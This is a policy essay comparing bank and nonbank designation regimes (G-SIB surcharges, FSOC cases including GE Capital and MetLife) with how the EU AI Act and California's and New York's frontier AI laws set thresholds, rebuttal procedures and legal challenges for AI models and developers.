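| 130–229 | 1.0% | €10 billion |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | €15 billion |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | €20 billion |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | €25 billion |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | €35 billion |

If the Committee had set a single surcharge of 2% for every bank that scores 130 or more, a bank whose score rose from 129 to 130 would need another €20 billion of capital. If shareholders' money costs the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra capital would cost it €1 billion a year. With the real steps, crossing 130 costs half that, €500 million a year, and crossing into each of the next three steps adds €250 million.

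Smaller steps would help more. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed setting the surcharge for US banks in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, which would cut a €5 billion jump to €1 billion. But there would also be five times as many boundaries, and at each one a bank gains by reporting a slightly lower score.

In 2019, the Fed adopted four categories for large US banks, and several duties vary by category. One is the liquidity coverage requirement, under which a bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

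| Category | Banks | Liquidity coverage | Fed stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | US G-SIBs | 100% | Every year |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion of cross-border activity | 100% | Every year |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet commitments | 85%, or 100% with heavy short-term funding | Every year |
| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets | None, or 70% with heavy short-term funding | Every two years |

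If a bank expected to lose $40 billion in those 30 days, it would have to hold $40 billion, $34 billion, $28 billion or nothing, depending on its category and funding. Silicon Valley Bank was in the group that had to hold nothing. The largest drop between tiers is at the bottom, where the requirement falls from 70% of the expected loss to zero, compared with 15 percentage points between the higher tiers.

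The categories use eight dollar thresholds, including the two that define heavy short-term funding. A bank near a boundary has to track several of them, since crossing any one could move it into a higher category.

More boundaries would mean more disputes about AI models too. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a company whose estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 can't be sure whether the true figure is above 10^26. On a logarithmic scale, this uncertain zone covers 9% of the range from 10^24 to 10^27. With three well-spaced thresholds in that range, the uncertain zones would cover 27% of it. Each dispute would matter less, though, because fewer duties would change at each threshold.

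### Which AI duties come in degrees

Capital is easy to grade because a bank can hold a little more of it. Some AI duties are similar.

| Duty | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A few days of automated tests | Months of attempts by outside experts to make the model do harm |
| Routine reporting | Once a year | Every month |
| Outside audit | A review of documents before release | Auditors who work inside the company all year |
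| Security | Protection against ordinary criminals | Protection against a foreign intelligence service |

Even testing and security duties can be graded only in certain ways. A regulator can ask for less depth in each test, but if it lets a company test for cyberattacks and skip biological weapons, the second danger goes unexamined. It can also vary how strong an attacker the company's security must be able to stop. But it can't sensibly let a company protect only three of its four copies of a model, because a thief could steal the unprotected one.

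Other duties have no useful partial version. A company either reports a serious incident to the state or it doesn't, and a ban on false statements has to cover all of them. California and New York sensibly apply both rules to every frontier developer, but this makes the lack of fines in the lower tier harder to justify. The power to shut a model down also has no useful partial version, since a shutdown that leaves some copies running may achieve very little.

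Independent audits are the duty the states seem most likely to add. Illinois will require them from 2027 under its frontier AI law, SB 315. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for independent testing throughout training and use, state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, and emergency shutdown orders. These recommendations, which are not yet law, would move California away from letting large companies write their own rules. They would also make it more important to grade duties by company size, because an audit that would be a minor expense for OpenAI could take up much of a start-up's budget.

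The AI Act has two tiers of duties, a basic set for all general-purpose models and four more for systemic-risk models. The upper tier isn't divided further, so a model just above 10^25 FLOP has the same four extra duties as one trained with a hundred times as much compute. Some of the wording leaves room for judgement, such as Article 55's requirement for an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. What is adequate for a mediocre model may be far too little for the best one. The AI Office could therefore demand more for some models than for others without new legislation, though providers would find its demands harder to predict than duties fixed by category.

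### Designating the developer instead of the model

The EU designates models, while bank regulators designate whole firms. California's and New York's laws consider both the model and the firm. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a large enough model, and the extent of its duties then depends on its revenue.

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for going further in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed regulating the few companies that develop the most advanced AI, chosen by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a rule would cover.

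They argue, in part, that no property of a single model stays a good proxy for long because training methods change every year, whereas a company that spends billions on frontier research is likely to be near the frontier whatever method it uses. They also point out that much of the risk is not specific to one model. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, lose valuable methods to a spy, or ignore its safety staff. Rules for the whole company can address these risks, and a spending trigger exempts small companies.

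Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act also had a spending threshold, but it applied to each model. The Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, as well as models distilled from them for more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The amendments dropped the distillation rule, replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold and would apply to companies that spent at least $100 million in the previous year, if they had also spent at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

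Revenue is a poor substitute for research spending, because a well-funded company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. A new bill in New York, the RAISE Act 2.0, tries to address this with a spending threshold. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. These companies would have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, and state-licensed examiners would check their safety practices.

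A spending trigger can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A trigger based on all research spending would include those experiments, but a company that learned mostly from other people's published work could still stay below $1 billion. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, and it will get worse as training becomes cheaper.

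Spending on frontier AI is also hard to measure. A company like Google pays engineers and buys chips that serve many products, so someone has to decide how much of the cost belongs to frontier AI. A broad definition would include a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software. Spending is still easier to check than training compute, because auditors know how to examine a company's accounts and no outsider can do the same for its compute.

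A developer-based rule is weakest for models that people can download. If another company removes a model's safeguards, that company's own spending may be tiny, and the original developer's duties don't control what that company does. The EU's rule for modified models at least addresses such companies, although few will reach its compute indicator.

In April 2025, commenting on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds. The report provided the principles behind SB 53. Which companies to cover is one of the choices California still faces in putting the law into practice, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

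The case for compute has weakened since then, but a legislature could use spending to choose which companies to cover and capabilities to decide which of their models need the most testing. Companies would still get the advance notice that a compute threshold gives, since a company knows its budget before it trains a model.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they are not frontier models under SB 53, though all of them may be above the EU threshold.

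Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations last year and has now trained a better one with 6 × 10^25. It is still a large frontier developer, because SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no expiry date. But the duty to publish a risk assessment applies only to frontier models, and the new model isn't one. The company can therefore release it without an assessment, even though it is more dangerous than the first. The company also doesn't have to report a serious incident that the new model causes, because the law only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

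The whistleblower section is broader, protecting safety staff at a frontier developer who warn about catastrophic risk from any of the company's general-purpose models, whatever their training compute. An employee could report the new model to the attorney general with legal protection even though the company had no duty to tell the state anything.

A company that has never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model is outside both laws, however large its revenue. The RAISE Act 2.0 might not change this. If the bill keeps the present definition of a frontier model, a company could spend $10 billion on research and remain outside the law by training efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

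California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. They do not seem to have expected large companies to train models at the frontier with less compute than the law's definition requires.

The simplest fix would be to lower the threshold to 10^25. This would burden start-ups less in California than in the EU, where a start-up whose model crosses that line has all four extra duties. In California, it would have to publish some basic facts, report serious incidents and protect its whistleblowers, and only companies with more than $500 million in revenue would need a full safety framework. But as training becomes more efficient, the best models would eventually fall below 10^25 too.

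The other duties would stay effective for longer if they used the broader wording of the whistleblower section. Once a company counted as a frontier developer, it would have to assess and report on any general-purpose model at least as capable as its existing frontier models, however little compute the new model used. The company would have to compare the models' capabilities itself, and might be tempted to underrate the new one. Outside auditors could check that comparison, but not for a company that had never crossed the threshold, because it would have no duties at all.

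## GE Capital's exit from designation and the AI Act's rebuttal procedure

Under California's and New York's laws, a company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer indefinitely. US financial regulators have more experience of ending designations. The FSOC designated four nonbank financial companies in 2013 and 2014, and none was still designated by the end of 2018. One of them, GE Capital, got its designation removed by selling more than half of its assets. The AI Act also lets a provider argue that its model should not be classified as a systemic-risk model, but the provider cannot reduce the compute it has already used to train the model.

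### How the FSOC designates a company

The FSOC has ten voting members, most of them heads of federal financial regulators. According to its March 2026 proposal for new guidance, it can designate a company if serious financial distress at the company could threaten US financial stability, or if the company's size, links or mix of activities could do so. Two-thirds of the members then serving must vote for designation, which means seven when every seat is filled. The Treasury Secretary must be one of them, and so can block any designation alone.

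The FSOC chose its four companies in three stages. A company reached the second stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt or short-term debt equal to 10% of its assets. Staff then studied the remaining companies using public information and other regulators' data. In the last stage, they asked each company for confidential figures, which could take many months.

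To protect the company, the Dodd-Frank Act also requires the FSOC to send it written notice of a proposed designation, with an explanation. The company has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which the FSOC must hold within another 30 days. The FSOC must make a final decision within 60 days of the hearing, and the company can then challenge it in court.

The FSOC must review each designation at least once a year, and rescinding one takes the same two-thirds vote as making it. Guidance that the FSOC revised around the start of 2015 also provided for a deeper review every five years, according to American Banker's *GE Capital asks regulators to rescind SIFI label*. ("SIFI" is the industry's abbreviation for a systemically important financial institution.) The yearly review keeps a designation from continuing just because nobody has reconsidered it, but the designation stays if fewer than two-thirds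 vote to rescind it.

### How GE Capital got out

GE Capital was the finance arm of the industrial group General Electric. At the end of 2012 it had about $539 billion in assets, more than ten times the FSOC's first filter. It lent to consumers and medium-sized companies, leased aircraft and owned banks. It also owed about $43 billion in commercial paper, short-term debt that a company usually repays by selling more of it. If investors stop buying, the company has to find the cash within weeks. In the 2008 crisis, GE Capital had needed government guarantees to keep borrowing. A&O Shearman's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Votes to Rescind Designation of GE Capital* (2016) lists GE Capital's reliance on short-term funding among the FSOC's main concerns when it designated the company in July 2013.

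In April 2015, General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. ThinkAdvisor's *FSOC votes to rescind GE Capital's SIFI designation* (2016) reports that it had sold more than $150 billion of the business by the time the designation was rescinded. GE Capital's commercial paper had fallen from $43 billion to about $5 billion, so a refusal by investors to renew it would have left a much smaller funding gap. The FSOC found that total assets had fallen by more than half since the designation. GE Capital no longer owned a US bank or lent to American consumers and small businesses.

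GE Capital sought its release without waiting for its yearly review. American Banker's *GE Capital no longer a systemic threat* reports that the company met Treasury officials periodically after it decided to sell. It filed a formal request on 31 March 2016, and the FSOC voted unanimously to release it that June. FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital* quotes a statement in which Treasury Secretary Jack Lew called designation "a two-way process".

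This was an easy case because the company had fixed the problems the FSOC had identified in 2013. It is less clear how much designation contributed to those changes. General Electric said in 2015 that large finance companies funded this way could no longer earn acceptable returns, and its shareholders might have pushed for the sale even without designation. The sale also moved the loans to other companies, including Wells Fargo, which was itself on the list of global systemically important banks.

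The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, asked at the time whether another company would need to take steps as dramatic as GE Capital's to lose its designation, or whether smaller ones would be enough. The answer that emerged from the next two releases was not very satisfying.

### AIG and Prudential

The US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008. The FSOC voted unanimously to designate it in July 2013, as one member recalls in FSOC's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members* (2017). Reviews in 2014 and 2015 found too little change to justify releasing it, according to a letter from Senators Warren and Whitehouse (2017). In September 2017, under a new administration, the FSOC voted six to three to end AIG's designation. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) reports that the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve voted to end it, while the heads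 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the consumer finance regulator and the housing finance regulator voted against.

The majority argued that AIG had cut its debt and its derivatives business since 2013, and also relied on new analysis of how much damage AIG's failure would do. According to Banking Finance Law Daily (2017), Martin Gruenberg, who headed the deposit insurer, thought nothing material had changed since 2013 to reduce the original concerns. Mel Watt, the housing finance regulator, objected that the FSOC had never assessed AIG separately on the second legal ground, its size and activities, and could not release it without doing so. Keith Noreika, then acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, accused the dissenters of "insatiable process concerns", as quoted in Business Insurance's *Competitive impact, financial market stability debated in AIG SIFI designation*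 (2017).

Regulators disagreed about whether the vote to free AIG from federal oversight had passed. It needed a two-thirds majority, and six of the ten members had voted in favor. Six votes were enough only if the total excluded the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who had recused himself. According to Tracy (2017), in *Regulators Disagreed Sharply on Freeing AIG of Federal Oversight*, Watt said that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had decided on his own that six was enough, then put that ruling to a vote that needed only a simple majority.

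Prudential, another insurer, left in October 2018. The vote was unanimous, but the case for release was harder to see from the balance sheet, since Prudential had grown from about $709 billion in assets at the end of 2012 to about $832 billion at the end of 2017. The FSOC relied heavily on a new assessment of how losses at Prudential would spread and how its policyholders would behave in a crisis. Jeremy Kress, a law professor and former Federal Reserve lawyer, called the release unwise and illegal. (The fourth company, the insurer MetLife, had won its release in court.)

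Outsiders could check the FSOC's decision to release GE Capital by comparing the company's accounts with the reasons the FSOC gave in 2013. They can't check a decision that way when the regulator has changed its analysis, as it did with Prudential. If the FSOC overestimated the danger from Prudential in 2013, keeping the designation would have been a mistake, however large the company had become. But a regulator that changes its analysis needs to explain what was wrong with the old one, especially if its members have changed since.

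### Three versions of the guidance

In 2012 the FSOC issued its first guidance on how it intends to use its powers, and it has rewritten that guidance twice since. Under the 2019 version, the FSOC would deal with risky activities first, across all the companies engaged in them, and designate a single company only if that failed. That version also created what the Congressional Research Service calls "off-ramps", chances for a company to fix the problem before or after designation. The 2023 version removed most of these hurdles to designation. In March 2026 the FSOC proposed to bring them back.

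| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address risky activities before designating a company? | Yes | No fixed order | Yes |
| Show that the benefits justify the costs? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into distress? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat to stability? | Severe damage to the broader economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the broader economy |

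Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that the requirements to weigh costs and assess the likelihood of distress are also consistent with the court decision in MetLife's case. The proposal would not require the FSOC to find that distress is likely. Because distress is hard to predict, the FSOC would use the assessment only to judge how much good a designation would do.

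As far as the public record shows, the proposal is not yet final, so the 2023 guidance still applies. U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the FSOC discussed the comments it had received and would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". An account of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), covers a budget vote and other business but does not mention the guidance.

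In *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expects the change to "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The campaign group Public Citizen opposes it for that reason in its *Comment to FSOC* (2026), written with two other groups. Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz made the academic case against the earlier version in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019), arguing that a company's danger comes from how its activities combine and how it manages them, so rules for each activity can miss it. Also, the FSOC can only recommend such rules to other agencies, and by 2019 it had done so once, for money market funds.

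So far the guidance has made less difference than either side might expect. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the financial agencies' inspectors general (CIGFO), found that the FSOC did not select any company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. Its designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but never met in that time. The FSOC had removed the 2019 hurdles eight months before the period ended. That is a short time for such a slow process, but the easier rules did not produce a rush of designations.

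### What Article 52 allows

Article 52 of the AI Act gives providers a faster and much less detailed procedure. With the notification due within two weeks, a provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, it must reject them, and the model counts as one with systemic risk. The Commission must also publish and update a list of such models, while protecting trade secrets.

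| | FSOC | AI Act, model above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case first? | The FSOC | The provider |
| When do the extra duties start? | After a final decision | As soon as the model crosses the threshold |
| Hearing | Yes, on request | None in Article 52 |
| Deadline for the decision | 60 days after the hearing | None in Article 52 |
| Who decides? | Two-thirds of the members, including the Treasury Secretary | The Commission |
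| Later review | Every year, without a request | No right to one in Article 52 |

Article 52 of the AI Act lets a provider request reassessment six months after a designation, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. But the provision covers models that the Commission has designated by its own decision, a route meant mainly for models below the compute threshold. It does not mention models that the law presumes to be systemic because of their compute. The Commission could still listen to a provider of such a model, and refusing to look at good new evidence would be hard to defend. Even so, most providers of systemic-risk models have no right comparable to GE Capital's right to an annual review.

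A provider that expects to cross the threshold may also have to notify the Commission before the model exists, in which case its arguments about the model's specific characteristics have to rest on forecasts. Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and expects a mediocre model. It can project upwards from the results of smaller models it has trained the same way. Six months later it could test the finished model, but the time for submitting arguments would have passed.

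A sensible fix would be to treat the first submission as provisional and let the provider add test results once training ends. The duties would apply in the meantime, so the public would lose nothing by the delay. But a small company would pay for months of evaluations and security before learning whether it needed them, and that expense might be substantial.

### What a provider would have to prove

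Providers also need to know what they must disprove. Article 51 classifies a model as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities, which suggests that capability alone is enough. Hacker and colleagues argue, however, that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it, so the risk must be significant and able to spread. Otherwise, they point out, the law would cover one of the most advanced models even if near-perfect safeguards meant it posed no real danger.

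The wording of Article 52 supports the view that a model can have high-impact capabilities without posing systemic risk. It lets a provider argue that a model poses no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement of high-impact capabilities. This would make little sense if every model with those capabilities were systemic by definition. A model that triggers the presumption by crossing 10^25 FLOP but turns out to be weak does not meet the requirement, so limiting the clause to such cases would not fit its wording.

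The Commission's guidelines emphasise capability. They direct providers towards evidence of how the model compares with the most advanced ones, such as measured or forecast benchmark results. Hacker and colleagues accept part of this approach, citing the guidelines for the view that high-impact capabilities are those specific to the most advanced models, not common ones such as writing text.

The disagreement matters only for some models. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold but old, and Meta could show that its benchmark results fall far below those of the best models of 2026. That argument should work on either reading, since both require high-impact capabilities. The readings lead to different results for a hypothetical model that matches the best in the world but runs only on its provider's computers, for 200 vetted hospitals, behind strong filters. If only capability counts, the provider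 has nothing to argue. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, it could try to show that the risk is small or cannot spread.

It would still have a hard time. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help from the model and every one fails. If the attempts are independent and typical of real attacks, a standard rule of statistics puts the highest plausible success rate at about three divided by the number of attempts:

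3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

So a million real attempts could still produce up to 1,000 successes. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million failed attempts, which is one reason it is much harder to prove that a strong model is safe than to prove that a model is weak. Real attackers also learn from one another, so one success may quickly lead to many, and assuming that attempts are independent makes the model look safer than it is.

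### ByteDance and the weight of a number

No court has yet ruled on Article 52. The closest guide is *ByteDance v Commission*, which the EU's General Court decided in July 2024 under the Digital Markets Act. That act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need in order to reach their customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it crosses thresholds including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU and a market value of €75 billion. A company can contest this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is, exceptionally, not a gatekeeper, and the AI Act uses the same phrase.

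ByteDance's TikTok easily met the user threshold. The company argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China and that its European revenue was modest. It also argued that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram, and that TikTok's users also used rival apps. These arguments were plausible, but the court rejected all of them. The court reasoned that ByteDance's worldwide value showed it had the money to build up TikTok in Europe, wherever that money came from. TikTok had also grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU within a few years, and kept its position after Meta and Google launched competing video services. The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning but upheld the decision.

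The court accepted that a company must show with a high degree of plausibility that the presumption is open to question, not just raise a doubt about it. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

The presumption can be rebutted, though. The Commission designated ByteDance in September 2023, and on the same day it accepted arguments from Google, Microsoft and Samsung against designating Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, all of which had crossed the user thresholds. A few months later, after longer investigations, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing.

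Under the Digital Markets Act, a company only has to cast enough doubt on the presumption for the Commission to open one of those investigations. The AI Act is harsher because Article 52 has no second stage, so a provider must demonstrate the absence of systemic risk straight away. The Digital Markets Act also requires the Commission to review every gatekeeper at least once every three years, which is more than the AI Act requires.

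An AI provider has one advantage over ByteDance, which is that training compute is a much looser proxy for the danger the AI Act addresses than user numbers are for the market power the Digital Markets Act addresses. A platform with 45 million users is likely to matter to businesses. A court might therefore give more weight to direct evidence that a particular AI model is weak. It would probably be less persuaded by a provider that admits its model is strong but relies on its filters to make it safe.

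### Compute never falls

GE Capital exited designation by reducing its assets and commercial paper. A company that fails to rebut the presumption at the start can't do the same with training compute, because it is a running total that can only grow. Storing the model's parameters with fewer digits makes it cheaper to run but does not change the total. A provider can distil the model into a smaller one that counts as using less compute, but this creates a new model and leaves the original in place.

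Release from the duties therefore has to depend on something other than the number that triggered them. The obvious candidate is that better models have come along, since the AI Act measures capabilities against the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" because an older model can lose its classification even though its risks and the places where people use it have not changed. The argument also fits badly with Article 52, under which providers argue from the model's own characteristics, and a competitor's new model isn't one of them. Being overtaken proves very little on its own, but it is a decent reason for release if few people still use the model and it never did well on dangerous tasks.

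Withdrawing a model is the closest equivalent to GE Capital's asset sales. If a provider stops offering a model and nobody else has a copy, the public can no longer misuse it, but the provider's staff or someone who steals it still could. It would make sense to drop the duty to evaluate new uses at once but keep the security duty until the provider has deleted the model. The Act does not divide the duties this way, so the AI Office would have to do so by choosing which ones to enforce.

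New safeguards are a more doubtful reason to lift a model's designation. A provider might train its model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, or add a second model that checks its answers. The duties in Article 55 exist to bring about such improvements. A supervisor would not release a bank from its capital requirement because the bank held the required capital. If the Commission released the model because the safeguards worked, the provider could also weaken them the next day to save money or please customers. GE Capital's changes were harder to undo, since it would have had to buy back whole businesses. A release based on safeguards should therefore lapse if the provider removes them, and the provider should have to report any change to them.

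New evidence can be the best reason to revise a risk assessment, provided that it is more than a change of mind. For example, early tests might suggest that a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure for making a pathogen. A year later, researchers might give 200 novices the same task in a real laboratory, half with the model and half with ordinary internet access, and find that both groups do equally badly. That would be a strong reason to revise the first assessment of that risk, but it would not show whether the model can break into computer networks.

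New evidence can also show that a model is riskier than first thought, as users find ways to draw new capabilities from it after its release. If the Commission reassesses a model only when the provider asks, it will mostly see evidence that the risk is lower. The FSOC's yearly review avoids this bias because it takes place whether or not the company wants it.

The Commission should publish its reasons whenever it releases a model from designation. The FSOC published its reasons for releasing GE Capital and its members' disagreements about AIG, so anyone can still judge those decisions. Under Article 52, the public gets only the list of systemic-risk models. If the Commission accepted a provider's arguments, outsiders might learn of it only by noticing that a model was missing from the list.

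### Models that anyone can download

Most of these reasons no longer apply once a provider releases a model's weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run it. Copies stay in use even if the provider closes its own service, and nobody has to switch to a safer version. Users can also train away the model's refusals, so tests of the original don't show what a retrained copy would do. An experiment like the one with the novices would have to include a version without safeguards.

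The remaining grounds for lifting a downloadable model's designation are that other models have overtaken it or that new evidence covers its modified copies. Both take time, so a downloadable model should usually stay designated for longer than one that its provider controls.

There is a good argument for ending some, but not all, of the duties on the provider of an old downloadable model. The provider can do little about the model any more, so the duties may bring it costs without making anyone safer. Protecting the weights from theft, for example, is pointless when they are already on the internet. But the provider may still hear about serious incidents before anyone else does, and defenders can learn from new tests what attackers can do with the model.

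Providers of open models also have more to gain from a successful rebuttal. The AI Act exempts general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some of the basic documentation duties, unless they are systemic-risk models. An open-model provider that persuades the Commission therefore escapes both the four extra duties and much of the ordinary paperwork, which gives the Commission a strong reason to check the provider's case carefully.

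## MetLife's court victory and legal challenges to AI designations

MetLife was the only one of the four companies designated by the FSOC to get its designation overturned in court. A designation depends on a forecast of harm that has not happened, and a judge ruled that the FSOC had not made that forecast properly. An AI regulator that designates models one at a time would face the same difficulty, although European judges, and American judges in a national-security case, have deferred much more to governments.

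### Why MetLife won

The FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering designation. Over the next year or so, its staff met with the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. In December 2014, after this long review, the council's members voted nine to one to designate MetLife and gave it an explanation of about 300 pages. The council's independent insurance expert cast the vote against.

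Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a designated company can ask a federal court to rescind the designation, but only on the ground that it is "arbitrary and capricious". The judge checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave reasons that fit the evidence, and may not substitute her own view for the agency's. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) rejected MetLife's argument that it was not enough of a financial company to be eligible for designation, but found three failures by the Council serious enough to rescind the designation.

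The first concerned how likely MetLife was to fall into distress. The FSOC's 2012 guidance had sorted its evidence into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability were meant to show how much damage a company's distress could do, while borrowing, reliance on funding that could run out, and existing supervision were meant to show how vulnerable the company was to distress. When the FSOC designated MetLife, it used all six to judge the damage and assumed the distress. It argued that the weaknesses that cause a company's distress also spread it, and that estimating a probability would set a "falsely precise" threshold. Collyer replied that an agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but the FSOC had insisted throughout that it had changed nothing.

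The second failure was that the FSOC didn't estimate the size of the losses. The guidance defined a threat to stability as an impairment of financial markets severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy. The FSOC only added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife. For example, it said investors holding $30.6 billion of one kind of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses" on it. MetLife wanted the FSOC to subtract from its total $48.7 billion in collateral, which creditors could seize if MetLife didn't pay. The FSOC answered that collateral only shifts the risk, because creditors would sell the assets they seized and push down prices for everyone who owned similar ones.

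That is a good economic argument, but the FSOC had not estimated the losses or the fall in prices. Collyer wrote, "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

The third failure was that the FSOC refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The FSOC pointed out that Congress had required cost-benefit analysis in other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act but not for designation. It also argued that the costs would come from rules the Federal Reserve had not yet written. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate power plants where "appropriate and necessary" could not ignore cost. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. Collyer counted cost as one of them, partly because MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more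 likely to fail, an argument the FSOC never answered.

In the first two failures, the FSOC broke its own guidance. It could have amended that guidance openly before designating MetLife, as it did in 2023 when it dropped the assessment of likelihood. But the ruling on cost would bind the FSOC whatever its guidance said. That ruling is also the weakest part of the decision, because the cost of supervision is a risk to financial stability only if it is large enough to endanger the company, and Collyer did not find that it was.

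### The abandoned appeal and the end of *Chevron*

In 2017 the Treasury proposed similar requirements for every future designation, including a cost-benefit analysis and numerical estimates of the damage. Kress and colleagues called these barriers "onerous" and argued that they could leave the financial system open to the same dangers as in 2008. The worst chains of loss are hard to describe in advance, which is one reason to share their worry. Before September 2008, few people could have predicted that Lehman's failure would start a run on money market funds, let alone estimated what it would cost.

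Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring have argued that the power to designate works partly as a threat that discourages companies from becoming dangerous. If they are right, weighing one company's costs against the benefit of supervising it leaves out much of the benefit of designation, because it ignores the companies that stay simpler to avoid being designated.

The FSOC appealed, but the administration changed before the appeals court ruled. In January 2018 the court dismissed the appeal at the joint request of the FSOC and MetLife. The appeals court had reversed Collyer in 2017, but only on whether some court papers should stay sealed. No higher court has decided whether she was right about the designation, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling.

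The FSOC had also asked for *Chevron* deference, which courts no longer give. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still leave a decision to the agency.

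After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not defer to the FSOC on whether the statute requires it to consider cost, but might still conclude that the words "deems appropriate" leave that choice to the council. *Loper Bright* did not change how judges review forecasts, such as the prediction that MetLife's distress would damage the economy. A federal agency applying an AI law would have less say over what "frontier model" means than over how dangerous a particular model is.

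### What an AI designation would have to show

Suppose Congress let an agency designate individual AI models, and the agency wanted to designate a hypothetical model called Heron because criminals could use it to shut down hospital networks.

The agency finds that 400 hospitals use the kind of software Heron can attack, and that a long shutdown costs a hospital $5 million. Multiplying the two gives $2 billion, the same sort of figure as the FSOC's total of exposures. Losses would reach that amount only if every attack worked and no hospital could defend itself.

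To turn this into a prediction, the agency tests Heron on copies of hospital networks, and it breaks into 30% of them. That would be 120 of the 400 hospitals. Backups play the part that collateral played for MetLife. If 80 of the 120 hospitals have good backups and lose only $500,000 each, the total is:

(40 × $5 million) + (80 × $500,000) = $240 million

This is about an eighth of the first figure. It could still be wrong, but Heron's provider can see each step and dispute it.

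Suppose the agency then estimates the chance of such an attack at 5% a year if Heron is available without extra duties, and 2% if it isn't, since criminals have other tools. Heron then adds three percentage points to the annual risk, or $7.2 million a year in expected harm (0.03 × $240 million). If the extra duties would prevent half of that harm and cost the provider $2 million a year, designation's $3.6 million annual benefit exceeds its cost. If Heron adds only one percentage point, the benefit falls to $1.2 million, which is less than the cost.

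No one can reliably distinguish one percentage point from three when estimating the risk of an attack that has never happened. The FSOC's complaint about false precision is therefore stronger for AI than it was for insurance, where regulators at least have records of companies that failed. It is stronger still for catastrophes. A one in 10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster means an expected loss of $100 million a year, while a one in a million chance means $1 million. The choice between those estimates could decide the case, and no test could show which was closer to the truth.

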